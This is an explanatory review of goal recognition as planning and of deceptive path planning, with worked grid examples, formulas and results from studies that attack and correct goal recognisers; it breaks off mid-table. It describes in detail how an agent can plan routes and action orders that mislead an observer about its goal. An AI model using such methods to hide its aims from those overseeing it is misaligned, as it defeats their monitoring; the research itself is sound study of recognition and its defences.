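# Goal recognition and deception in planning-based human-machine interaction

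## How a planner can be used to infer a goal

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. For example, a surveillance system might infer which gate an airport passenger is heading for before they arrive, or a household robot might infer what someone plans to cook when they take out a pan. The agent pursuing the goal is the *actor*, and the agent inferring it is the *observer*; either may be a human or a machine. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a 2021 review, distinguishes goal recognition from two related tasks. Activity recognition labels what someone is doing now, such as washing a plate, while plan recognition reconstructs their whole course of action, past and future. Goal recognition identifies only the goal, so it is the better choice when a quick answer matters more than a detailed one.

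Since 2009, one family of methods has inferred an actor's goal using automated planners, which are programs built to find a course of action for a known goal. The observer runs the planner on every goal the actor might have and compares the results with what the actor has done so far. An actor can run the same calculation to mislead an observer, inform a partner or obstruct an opponent.

### Planning problems and recognition problems

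A classical planning problem describes a world in which nothing happens by chance. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as that the robot is in the corner and the box is by the door. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, the robot can pick up the box only if it is where the box lies, and afterwards the robot holds the box and the box no longer lies there. Every action has a cost, usually 1. The problem also specifies an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts to bring about. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is *optimal* if no other plan for that goal has a lower cost.

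A goal recognition problem keeps the world and the initial state but replaces the single goal with a set of *candidate goals*, one of which the actor is actually pursuing. It adds the *observations*, a sequence of actions or positions that may have gaps, and a *prior* probability for each candidate, which is how likely the observer thought that goal was before the actor did anything. The solution is the *posterior*, the probability of each goal given the observations. Meneguzzi and Pereira, in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, give the example of a robot that can fetch various objects around a room. After the robot makes a few moves towards the box in the corner, holding the box becomes its most likely goal.

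### From plan libraries to plan costs

For decades, an observer needed a plan library, a stored collection of plans, which it searched for the plan that best matched what it saw. Writing such a library by hand is laborious for activities in a kitchen and infeasible for travel through a city or at sea. Masters and Sardina (2019) point out in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that the number of ways to get from one place to another is potentially infinite.

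Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, removed the need for a plan library. They described plan recognition as "planning in reverse" and used a planner to generate plans as needed. In their first test, a goal remains possible only if some optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. In one of their examples, six lettered blocks stand in a tower, and the actor intends to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the actor lift T off A, lift R off E, and then pick T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed moves, so the observer rules out the other two words.

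The 2009 test can eliminate the correct goal because of a single wasted step. A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner gave the example of a walker on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, who wanders a little and ends up at the one marked E. The walk fits no optimal plan for any destination, so the test would reject all six.

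Their remedy was to compute two costs for each goal G: the cheapest plan that includes the observations O, and the cheapest plan that does not. Call the first minus the second Δ. If Δ is large, an actor pursuing G would have gone well out of its way to behave as it did, so the behaviour is poor evidence for G. The formula is

Pr(O | G) / Pr(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ),

where β is a positive constant that sets how sharply the observer penalises waste. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior to give the posterior. On the wandering walk the leading candidates are at first A, B and C, then C and D, and after the eleventh step E alone.

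An ordinary planner can compute the two costs. Ramírez and Geffner add to the problem a marker fact that becomes true only once the observed actions have occurred in order. Planning for G with the marker true gives the first cost, and planning for G with the marker false gives the second, so a problem with twenty candidate goals needs forty planner runs. They tested this on a word-spelling task with twenty candidate words. With a planner that guarantees optimal plans, the true word was always among the top-ranked ones, though about six words tied for first place when only a tenth of the actions were visible. Each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but it ranked the true word first in only 73% of cases even when every action was visible. The accuracy of the inference depends on the accuracy of the costs. In *A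 Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues still described the approach in 2024 as the cornerstone of later methods and the baseline for judging many of them.

### The cost difference, worked on a grid

For an actor that is only travelling somewhere, most of this work is unnecessary. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina proved that two shortcuts barely change the result. The first replaces the lowest-cost plan that avoids the observations with the lowest-cost route from the start. The two costs differ only when every optimal route to the goal runs through the observed points. The second drops the distance already travelled, which is the same for every candidate goal and so cannot change their order.

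What remains is the *cost difference*: the optimal cost to a goal from the actor's current position n, minus the optimal cost to it from the start s. With equal priors and β set to 1,

Pr(g | n) ∝ exp(−(cost(n, g) − cost(s, g))).

The sign ∝ means that the observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. A goal is more likely when its cost difference is lower. If the observer didn't subtract the cost measured from the start, a nearby goal would look likely before the actor had moved.

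For example, an actor might move on an open grid one cell at a time, left, right, up or down, at a cost of 1 per step. It starts at (5,0). Its real goal R is at (0,10), and a decoy goal D, which the observer might believe is the real one, is at (10,10). Both goals are 15 steps from the start.

| Actor's position | Steps left to R | Steps left to D | Cost difference for R | Cost difference for D | Probability of R |
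| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5,0), the start | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (4,0) | 14 | 16 | −1 | +1 | 0.88 |
| (3,6) | 7 | 11 | −8 | −4 | 0.98 |
| (5,6) | 9 | 9 | −6 | −6 | 0.50 |
| (7,6) | 11 | 7 | −4 | −8 | 0.02 |

At (3,6) the actor has taken at least 8 steps and is 7 steps from R, so its route to R can still be the optimal 15 steps. If it wanted D, its route would take at least 19 steps, four of them wasted. The odds depend only on these wasted steps and are exp(4) to 1, or about 55 to 1, in favour of R. At (5,6) the actor is six steps closer to both goals, so the observer has learned nothing about which one it wants.

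The 0.98 probability for R depends on β, the observer's prior beliefs and the shape of the function. Lowering β to 0.5, which makes the observer more tolerant of waste, would reduce the probability at (3,6) to 0.88. If β were 1 but the observer had initially thought D nine times as likely as R, it would be 0.86. Masters and Sardina applied the S-shaped curve from the 2010 likelihood to the cost difference. That curve is almost flat for large negative values, so it would leave R at about 0.50 at (3,6). To fix this, they added a large constant to every cost difference, and the larger the constant, the closer the result comes to that of the exponential above. The full 2010 calculation, with its two plans per goal, gives about 0.97.

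The formula uses the actor's start and current position but not the path between them, so an actor that walked twice around D before arriving at (3,6) gets the same 0.98 for R as one that went there directly. This is convenient for machines, because an airport could calculate the probabilities for every spot in the terminal in advance and watch only the places where a sensitive gate becomes the most likely destination. In tests on room layouts, the 2010 calculation took four to twelve times as long as the simpler formula. A person watching might not ignore the circling, however, and later experiments show that human observers do depart from the model.

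### Why the actor has to be roughly rational

All of this assumes that the actor prefers efficient plans to wasteful ones. Some such assumption is hard to avoid. Meneguzzi and Pereira note that a goal can have infinitely many plans if irrelevant actions are allowed, so an actor with no preference among plans could take any action while pursuing any goal, and its behaviour would rule none out. The 2009 method required perfect rationality, but the later formula is less strict, since wasteful actions lower a goal's probability without eliminating it.

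Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, found that some authors use "rational" to mean fully optimal and others to mean only sensitive to cost. They also point out that the observer usually judges the actor's efficiency by its own assumptions about cost. For example, a man with a bad knee who takes a longer route to avoid the stairs is behaving sensibly, but an observer that considers only distance will infer that he is going somewhere else.

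Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, make this objection with a similar example. A woman leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or her office to the southeast. Two routes to the grocery take the same time, and she always chooses the one that starts north, through a park. One day she sets off east. A cost-based observer rates the two destinations equally likely, but anyone who knew her habits would say she was going to work. GRAIL therefore learns from recorded examples how the actor behaves when pursuing each goal, and picks the goal whose learned behaviour best fits the new observations. In a simple grid world where actors had such habits, it was nearly always right, while another method that had learned optimal behaviour for each goal did little better than chance. This seems to me a strong case against planners only if the recordings exist.

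An observer watching a stranger or an enemy has no such recordings and may have only the cost of each plan as evidence.

The method also makes an approximation unrelated to the actor's character. It considers an optimal plan but ignores how many other plans are equally good. Masters and Sardina show a map with two optimal routes to one destination and 3,003 to another. If an actor is seen on a route that is optimal for both, the method gives both destinations the same score, although a traveller choosing at random among 3,003 routes would be much less likely to take that one.

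### Actors that ignore, help or mislead the observer

How far an observer can trust the assumption depends on the actor's attitude to being watched, so researchers classify recognition problems by that attitude. In *keyhole* recognition, the actor does not know about the observer or does not care, like a passenger who buys a coffee and walks to the gate. In *intended* recognition, the actor wants the observer to understand. On the grid, an actor that wants to make R obvious turns left immediately. This first step raises the probability of R to 0.88 without making the path longer, since the actor has to go left at some point anyway. In *adversarial* recognition, sometimes called deceptive or obstructed, the actor tries to hide its goal from the observer. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, give the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places while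 someone waits to learn which one, in order to send an assassin there.

A *naive observer* treats every case as keyhole recognition and does not expect deception, so when the actor reaches (7,6) it is 98% sure that the goal is D, whatever the actor's real goal. Much of the work on deceptive planning assumes such an observer. A less naive observer might notice when behaviour stops making sense. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes a formula that measures how suboptimal the actor seems and lowers the observer's confidence accordingly.

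The terms *simulation* and *dissimulation* come from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who wrote about deception in war and diplomacy. Simulation is showing something false, and dissimulation is hiding what is true. *Deceptive Path-Planning* defines both using probabilities. Simulation occurs at any step where some other candidate goal is strictly more probable than the real one, and its size is the gap between their probabilities. For an actor bound for R, standing at (7,6) is simulation with a gap of 0.96. Dissimulation occurs wherever the real goal is no more probable than some other candidate. Its measure is entropy, which is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. At (5,6) the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two goals. By these definitions every simulation is also a dissimulation, because making D look likelier than R also hides R.

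The two can take different numbers of steps. An actor heading for R can walk straight up the middle column to (5,10) and then turn left. Its goal stays completely ambiguous for ten of the 15 steps, and the route is still optimal. A route through (7,6) takes 19 steps. Choosing such routes well is itself a planning problem.

### Landmarks and centroids

This research also often uses *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches a given goal. If a wall with a single gap crossed the grid between the start and both goals, being at the gap would be a landmark for both R and D. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a terrorist who wants to leave a city by bus but must first call a partner from a phone booth that the police have not tapped. Having made the call is a landmark for her escape, so the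 police can stop her by tapping every booth before she calls.

Landmarks also let an observer recognise goals without assuming that the actor is efficient. The observer can check what share of each goal's landmarks the actor has achieved, and a detour does not lower that share. Finding every landmark is as hard as solving the planning problem, but fast methods find many of them.

A *centroid* is a state, reachable from the start, with the lowest average cost of reaching the candidate goals. With only R and D on the grid, every cell of the top row is a centroid, since the average distance to the two goals is 5 steps from each cell. With a third candidate at (5,8), the only centroid is (5,10), which is 5 steps from R, 5 from D and 2 from the third candidate, an average of 4. A centroid is a good place to wait while undecided. In the example from Pozanco and colleagues, the police car should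 start driving west before anyone knows which station the terrorist has chosen, because that brings it closer on average to the stations. A deceiver can also use centroids. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues build misleading plans from landmarks and centroids.

### One calculation, two users

An observer can use the table of probabilities for the grid to infer where the actor is going. An actor with the same table can look up what a naive observer will believe at each cell and choose its path accordingly. Masters and Sardina say that their deceptive planner "inverts" goal recognition, which suggests that the two are a single problem approached from opposite ends. But the table describes the observer's beliefs only while the observer trusts the actor to be roughly rational. An observer that suspects a trick needs a different table, and an actor that thinks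 the observer is suspicious needs yet another. It is therefore unclear whether deception and goal recognition are one problem or two.

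## Planning a route that hides its destination

In *Goal-Intention Recognition*, Sardina calls deceptive behaviour the "dual problem" of goal recognition. Masters and Sardina developed this idea in 2017 for an actor travelling across a map. The actor uses the observer's cost-difference formula to look for a route to its real goal that keeps the observer from identifying that goal for as long as possible.

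### Measuring how deceptive a route is

A step is *truthful* if it takes the actor to a location where the real goal is more probable than every other candidate. Any other step is *deceptive*, so a tie counts as deception. On the grid, the actor starts at (5,0), the real goal R is at (0,10) and the decoy D is at (10,10). The observer favours R everywhere left of the middle column, so steps into those cells are truthful. Steps into the middle column or any cell to its right are deceptive.

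Masters and Sardina measure a deceptive route in three ways. *Magnitude* is how strongly a single step misleads the observer, measured by the probability gap or entropy they use to define simulation and dissimulation. *Density* is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps on the route. An actor that walks left and then up takes 15 truthful steps, for a density of 1/15, while one that walks up the middle column and then left takes five, for 1/5. *Extent*, the subject of most of the 2017 paper, is how far the actor gets before the deception ends.

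The deception has to end because the observer eventually sees the actor stop at R. Every route therefore has a *last deceptive point*, after which every step is truthful. For the actor that walks up the middle column, this point is (5,10). Masters and Sardina call a route strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful. A route that strayed left to (4,3) and then returned to the column would be weakly deceptive. If the observer acted while the actor was at (4,3), it would send the assassin to the right place.

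Counting steps is a poor way to compare last deceptive points. Masters and Sardina imagine one route that stops being deceptive after 312 steps, with 200 still to go, and another that stops after 203 steps, with ten to go. The first deceives for longer, but the actor on the second is much closer to its goal when the observer catches on. They therefore use *path completion*, which ignores the steps taken so far and asks how much closer the actor is to its goal than when it started:

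completion(n) = cost(s, R) − cost(n, R),

where s is the start and n the actor's current position. Circling a decoy for an hour adds nothing to path completion. At (5,10), it is 15 − 5 = 10.

### The radius of maximum probability

Whatever route the actor takes, some area around R is truthful, meaning that the observer ranks R first there. The *radius of maximum probability* is the distance from R to the nearest deceptive location, so no route can have its last deceptive point inside that radius.

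The actor could find the radius by searching outwards from R and calculating probabilities until it reaches a deceptive location. Masters and Sardina found a formula that needs no probabilities at all. Suppose there is one decoy D, and consider a point n on a shortest route between R and D, at distance x from R. Its distance from D is cost(R,D) − x. The observer is undecided at n if the two cost differences are equal:

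x − cost(s,R) = (cost(R,D) − x) − cost(s,D).

Solving for x gives

x = (cost(R,D) + cost(s,R) − cost(s,D)) / 2.

No deceptive location can be closer to R than this. If a step costs the same in both directions, a location at distance x from R is at least cost(R,D) − x from D, because a route between R and D through that location can't be shorter than the shortest route. So at any smaller x, the cost difference is higher for D than for R, which makes R more probable. With several decoys, the actor calculates x for each and takes the minimum.

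On the grid, the radius is (10 + 15 − 15)/2 = 5, and (5,10) is a deceptive location exactly that far from R. Most locations five steps from R are not deceptive. At (0,5), for example, the observer would be almost certain that the goal is R. Adding a decoy at (2,10) would reduce the radius to (2 + 15 − 13)/2 = 2, because the actor could then walk to within two steps of R before the observer could tell whether the goal was R or the decoy.

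On some maps no location lies at exactly the calculated distance. The formula then gives only a lower bound, and the actor must use the nearest location further out. In their 2019 paper, Masters and Sardina extended the radius to continuous space, where the tipping point always exists. They also pointed out that an observer can use the radius to decide where to keep watch, without calculating probabilities for the whole map.

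The formula assumes the observer starts with no preference among the goals. If the observer initially thought D nine times as likely as R, it would still favour D when the actor reached (4,10), because the evidence for R there is only about 7 to 1. The radius would then shrink from 5 to 4.

### When deception costs nothing

Subtracting the radius from cost(s,R) gives the greatest path completion that any deceptive actor can achieve with a single decoy:

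(cost(s,R) + cost(s,D) − cost(R,D)) / 2.

This is large when the two goals are far from the start and close to each other. On the grid it is 10 out of a possible 15. If R were at (0,0) and D at (10,0), on opposite sides of the start, it would be zero, and the first step towards R would reveal the goal.

The actor may also be able to get that far without taking a longer route. On the grid, the route up the middle column still takes only 15 steps, because a shortest route to R and a shortest route to D are the same up to (5,10), where the actor turns. An actor that goes to D first and then back along the top row takes 25 steps and deceives the observer for 20 of them. It misleads the observer more strongly and for longer, but its last deceptive point is still (5,10), so it gets no closer to R before the deception ends.

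Whether deception lengthens the route depends on the map as well as on the direction of the goals. On the grid, the actor can make its upward and leftward moves in any order without lengthening the route. If it could cross open ground in a straight line, its shortest route to R would be about 11.2 units long. The radius would still be 5, but a route through (5,10) would be 15 units long, about a third longer than the shortest.

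### Four strategies and a test

Masters and Sardina propose four ways to plan the route. In all but the simplest, the route heads for a target. This target is a deceptive location at or just outside the radius, on the way from R to the decoy that gives the smallest radius.

The *decoy-first* strategy is pure simulation: the actor takes a shortest route to the decoy and then goes to R. In the *direct* strategy, the actor takes a shortest route to the target and then goes to R. This is the shortest way to pass through the target, but the actor may take truthful steps on the way there. The *biased* strategy is meant to reduce these steps by adjusting the planner's estimates of the distance to the target. Whenever a location seems closer to R than to the decoy, the planner multiplies its estimate by a constant greater than 1, so that the search favours the decoy's side. The *pruned* strategy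 removes every truthful location from the search for a route to the target, so the planner finds the shortest route that is deceptive all the way there.

To compare the strategies, Masters and Sardina took 50 route-finding problems on two video-game maps and added three random candidate goals to each. They cut every route off at the radius, since all routes are truthful beyond it, and used Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method to calculate the observer's probabilities at several points along the remaining part.

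| Route | Mean cost | Deceptive at 10% of the way to the radius | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Decoy-first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| Biased | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pruned routes' perfect scores are unsurprising, because the search had already discarded every location where this kind of observer would rank R first. Their lengths are more informative. On average, a decoy-first route was 74% longer than the shortest route, while a pruned route was only 15% longer. Nearly all of that 15% came from going to the target, and avoiding truthful steps on the way added just 3.5 units. The shortest routes made no attempt to deceive, but they were still deceptive at the halfway point in 40% of the problems.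 The bias seems to have achieved very little.

The extra distance a deceptive route requires varies from map to map. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) tested the same four strategies on a problem where the shortest route had a length of 8.24 and the pruned route 13.07, which is 59% longer. The paper's own method addresses the magnitude of deception, which Masters and Sardina had left for later. It gives each location a value for how deceptive it is and looks for the most deceptive route within a fixed distance.

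The main drawback of the pruned search was that it took over 700 times as long as the direct strategy, because the program calculated the probabilities at each location as it went. Masters and Sardina propose calculating them beforehand, so that the search can look up whether a location is truthful. This makes sense for an actor that often travels across the same map, but for a single journey it only moves the work to an earlier stage.

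### The observer that these routes deceive

Masters and Sardina acknowledge two simplifying assumptions: the observer is naive, and it is rational, meaning it reasons as the cost-based method does. They consider this reasonable for a first or only encounter, but expect an observer that sees the same actor repeatedly to adapt. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, finding that earlier methods steadily lost their effect over 400 journeys watched by an observer that learned from each one.

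Even on a first encounter, a person may not reason according to the formula. Masters and Sardina remark that a human immediately realises the decoy isn't the real goal when the actor reaches it and doesn't stop. The automated observer considers only the current location, so it keeps identifying the decoy as the likely goal until the actor reaches the target. On the grid, a person would know the real goal with ten steps left on the decoy-first route, when the actor left D, but with only five left on the route up the middle column. An actor that takes ten extra steps to deceive a human observer may therefore end up worse off than one that takes the shortest route.

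Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested the decoy-first strategy on people. In their first study, 320 people each saw part of a route on a small grid with two possible goals and guessed where it was going. Decoy-first routes misled them far more often than shortest routes did, but only until about halfway. In the second study, with 240 participants and four possible goals, the strategy failed because it chose the decoy closest to the real goal, and the way there was also the shortest route to the real goal. Savas and colleagues' own method, which chooses the whole route according to the observer's predicted beliefs, misled people significantly more often than decoy-first did. They did not test the pruned search, so the comparison is with the crudest of the four strategies.

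The second study points to a weakness in extent as a measure. The radius is never larger than the distance from R to the nearest decoy, so a decoy right next to R always looks attractive. But such a decoy hardly protects the convoy's passenger, because an assassin sent there would still be close to R.

### Uncertain and unknown environments

All four strategies need a complete map on which every step has a known cost and outcome. Several groups have since relaxed this requirement. Savas and colleagues allowed for uncertain outcomes by using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose how often the actor should take each action in each situation. They tested this on Manhattan's street network with realistic random travel times. The actor took the shortest route when it had to arrive within 30 minutes with 80% probability, but headed for the decoy first when it had 40 minutes.

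Others turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Such an agent often learns a *Q-function*, which estimates the total reward it can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts well afterwards. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) replaced route costs with Q-functions, one for each candidate goal. For each action the agent takes, they calculated how far its value falls short of the value of the best available action for that goal. The sum of these shortfalls replaces the cost difference. It is zero if the agent has acted perfectly for that goal, and a larger sum means the goal is less likely.

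Liu and colleagues' *ambiguity model* chooses, from the actions that make progress towards the real goal, the one that keeps the observer most uncertain. It drops a decoy from the calculation once the decoy becomes implausible, because otherwise the agent zigzags to keep every goal plausible. They also tried an *irrationality model*, which mixes in moves that make no sense for any goal. It deceived the automated observer more, but some of its routes were over four times as long as the honest ones. The deceptive routes also made it harder for 69 human participants to identify the goal, even though the researchers had warned them that the agent might be hiding it.

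Liu and colleagues had computed the Q-functions for their route-planning tests from a known map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model breaks down if the agent has to learn the Q-functions by trial and error. The agent learns about each goal separately by practising honest journeys, so it learns the direct routes well but hardly visits the places between them, where a deceptive route runs. Lewis and Miller had the agent practise deceptive journeys instead, and used every journey to improve its estimates for all the goals. Its routes were then 1.1 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the original model.

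Lewis and Miller also replaced the passive observer with a pursuer that raced the agent to whichever goal it rated most probable. On grid maps, the pursuer caught an honest agent in 64.5% of trials and their deceptive agent in 54.0%. When the original ambiguity model had to learn by trial and error, the pursuer caught it in 79.5%. They had expected deception to help more, and found two ways it backfired. Sometimes a detour made the real goal less probable but still the most probable of the goals, so the pursuer kept going the right way while the agent lost time. At other times the pursuer headed for a decoy that was on its way to the real goal, which is the neighbouring-decoy problem again. Changing the pursuer's beliefs helps the agent only if it also changes where the pursuer goes.

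Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, built this into the planning. Their observer can close roads or raise the cost of using them, and it picks whichever intervention it expects to cost the actor most. The actor therefore prefers routes that give the observer little information that would help it choose. In grid tests where the observer intervened while the actor's goal was still in doubt, these routes cost less than both routes designed for a passive observer and cautious routes planned for the worst case.

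Other recent work aims to avoid planning from scratch for every map. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained an agent on six small grids. Without further training, it could deceive on larger grids and in a simulated forest where it saw only its immediate surroundings. The user sets how many extra steps the agent may take to deceive. The planner in Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, needs no training. It scores short stretches of path for progress and deceptiveness, picks one at random, with higher-scoring stretches more likely to be chosen, and repeats the process after a few steps. This lets the actor respond if its goal moves or its deadline changes, and several actors can plan together. The model still assumes a passive observer who expects everyone to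 take the best route.

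## Deceptive plans in general tasks, and defences against them

The route-planning strategies depend on a map, on which a program can measure the distance to each destination and find a place between two of them. Many goals don't involve travel. A robot may have to hide which tower of lettered blocks it is building, for example, but "halfway between two towers" has no obvious meaning. In 2023, Price and colleagues replaced the map with landmarks, centroids and *minimum covering states*, all of which a program can compute for any classical planning problem. A minimum covering state is one from which the furthest candidate goal is as close as possible.

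### Misleading plans from landmarks and central states

The landmark methods mostly change the order of steps the actor has to take anyway. In one example, a robot on a grid collects coloured keys to open padlocks. Its real goal requires four keys. One decoy goal requires three of those keys and a different fourth, and another requires only two. An optimal plan for the real goal takes 24 actions.

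The *similar landmarks* method picks the decoy that shares the most landmarks with the real goal. The robot completes that decoy and then heads for the real goal, which takes 48 actions. With the *shared landmarks* method, the robot collects the three keys that both goals require, starting with the nearest, and then the fourth key for the real goal, without ever going to the decoy. An observer that counts landmarks sees equal progress towards both goals until the robot collects the fourth key. This plan takes only 30 actions. The *combined* method adds a false clue by having the robot fetch the key that only the decoy requires before its own fourth key, for a total of 36 actions. The *most common landmarks* method considers all the decoys at once. The robot collects its four keys in order of how many candidate goals require them, which takes 34 actions.

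The other methods send the actor to a central state by an optimal plan, then to the real goal by another. On the grid with R at (0,10) and D at (10,10), every cell of the top row is a centroid, but only (5,10) is a minimum covering state, because it is five steps from both goals. Price and colleagues also tried leaving out the real goal when calculating the central state, so that the actor heads for the middle of the decoys. With only one decoy, this is the decoy-first strategy. Other variants use only the real goal and the candidate goal nearest the start, or use the state furthest from the goals instead of the most central one.

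### What counts as a deceptive action

To compare these methods, Price and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular recogniser. They call an action *truthful* if it is the first step of some optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, and *deceptive* otherwise. From this they calculate three numbers for a plan:

deceptive quantity = deceptive actions / all actions in the plan

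deception cost = (cost of the plan − cost of an optimal plan) / cost of the plan

deception score = deceptive quantity / deception cost

The score is meant to measure how much deception the actor achieves for its extra effort. Any plan with the lowest possible cost scores 0.

Here are four routes from (5,0) to R:

| Route | Steps | Deceptive steps (Masters and Sardina) | Deceptive actions (Price and colleagues) | Quantity | Cost | Score |
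| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, then up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up the middle column, then left | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To D, then to R | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| One step right, one step back, then left and up | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The two definitions give opposite results for the second route. Masters and Sardina count its first ten steps as deceptive because the observer can't tell whether the goal is R or D. Price and colleagues count none of them, because every step brings the actor closer to R. They argue that an observer who thinks the goal is either R or D has a true belief and so isn't deceived. This fits the common philosophical view that deceiving someone means deliberately causing or maintaining a false belief. But Bell and Whaley's theory treats hiding the truth as one of the two basic forms of deception, and the actor on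 the second route hides its goal.

An assassin unsure whether the destination is R or D has an even chance of choosing correctly, while one the actor has misled will go to the wrong place. False belief therefore protects the passenger better, but it requires a longer route, whereas creating doubt adds no distance on the grid. Doubt also becomes more useful as the number of candidates grows, since an assassin facing five equally likely destinations would be right only one time in five.

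It therefore makes sense to measure doubt and false belief separately. The new definition doesn't measure false belief either, because it depends on whether an action is efficient, not on what the observer believes. On the decoy route, a naive observer thinks D is the likelier goal after 19 of the 25 steps, but only the five steps to the right count as deceptive. The upward steps count as truthful because they also bring the actor closer to R, even along the right-hand edge, where the observer is almost certain that the actor wants D.

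The last two rows of the table show another problem with the score. On an open grid, each step away from R wastes exactly two steps, the step itself and the one that undoes it. The deceptive quantity is therefore always half the deception cost, and every route with at least one step away from R scores 0.5. A single step to the right and back scores the same as a full visit to the decoy. Price and colleagues give a score of 0.8 for one centroid plan on a grid, but this looks like a mistake. The plan has eight steps, one of them deceptive, and an optimal plan has six, so their formulas give 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5.

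Scores above 0.5 are possible in other tasks, where a false move may waste only one action. In the usual version of Logistics, a standard test domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages, a truck in the wrong place can drive straight to the right one. A high score there may therefore reflect how few actions the actor needs to correct a false move more than how well the plan deceives.

### Which plans deceived a recogniser

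Price and colleagues tested their twelve methods, along with a baseline that visits the decoy nearest the real goal, on a grid with keys and padlocks, on block-stacking and on Logistics. Each domain had ten problems with three candidate goals. They measured the share of each plan during which the recogniser did not rank the real goal first. The table gives the average plan cost and this share for the recogniser Mirroring with Landmarks, which uses planning and landmarks to update its answer after every action.

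| Method | Keys: cost | Keys: real goal not first | Blocks: cost | Blocks: real goal not first | Logistics: cost | Logistics: real goal not first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal plan | 6.8 | 31% | 8.0 | 33% | 13.7 | 40% |
| Nearest decoy first | 14.0 | 83% | 17.7 | 79% | 21.3 | 91% |
| Similar landmarks | 15.6 | 85% | 21.9 | 79% | 22.3 | 91% |
| Combined landmarks | 15.8 | 84% | 25.6 | 67% | 27.9 | 86% |
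| Shared landmarks | 6.8 | 31% | 13.0 | 40% | 17.5 | 40% |
| Centroid | 10.8 | 69% | 10.8 | 42% | 16.7 | 41% |
| Centroid of the decoys only | 11.6 | 73% | 12.6 | 57% | 22.9 | 78% |
| Minimum covering state | 11.0 | 52% | 14.6 | 42% | 15.4 | 44% |

The plans that completed a decoy goal deceived the recogniser for most of their length in all three domains, but their costs were high. Choosing the decoy by its landmarks worked about as well as choosing the nearest one, and the small differences between them mean little with ten problems per domain. The shared landmarks method did worse in the tests than its low cost in the four-key example suggested. In Logistics, its plans had a cost 28% above optimal and deceived the recogniser no more often than optimal plans did.

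Price and colleagues conclude that centroids and minimum covering states performed best in Logistics, based on a deception score of 0.81 for the centroid method and 0.72 for the similar landmarks method. But the recogniser failed to rank the real goal first in 41% of the centroid plan, compared with 40% of an honest plan. By this measure, the centroid method hardly deceived the recogniser in this domain. Heading for the centre of the decoys worked much better, though it had a slightly higher plan cost than completing a decoy and deceived the recogniser less.

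Landmarks plans are also faster to compute. In Logistics, the program took about 1.4 seconds to produce a similar landmarks plan and about two minutes to produce a centroid plan, because it had to call a planner from many different states to find the centroid.

### Correcting a recogniser that has been misled

Cao and colleagues point out that work on making recognisers more robust has dealt mainly with inefficient actors, noise and missing observations, and not with opponents who adapt. In *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2026) used two of the 2023 methods to attack two leading online recognisers, which give a new answer after every action. ORL lists the landmarks of each candidate goal in advance and checks them off as the actor achieves them. CLERNet uses a neural network to predict, from the actions so far, which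 facts belong to the goal.

They tested both recognisers on 350 problems in each of four domains, Blocksworld, Logistics, Depots and Driverlog. *Ranked first* is the percentage of observations after which the recogniser's top choice is the real goal. *Convergence* counts only those in the unbroken run that lasts to the end of the plan. For example, if the top choice is correct after each of actions 5 to 8 and 15 to 20 of a 20-action plan, the recogniser scores 50% for ranked first and 30% for convergence.

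The landmark attack is the similar landmarks method. In the centroid attack, the actor first goes to the centroid of the real goal and the two candidate goals most similar to it. The table shows the ranked-first percentages, averaged over the four domains.

| Recogniser | Honest plan | Centroid attack | Centroid attack, corrected | Landmark attack | Landmark attack, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
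| ORL | 43.6 | 28.8 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
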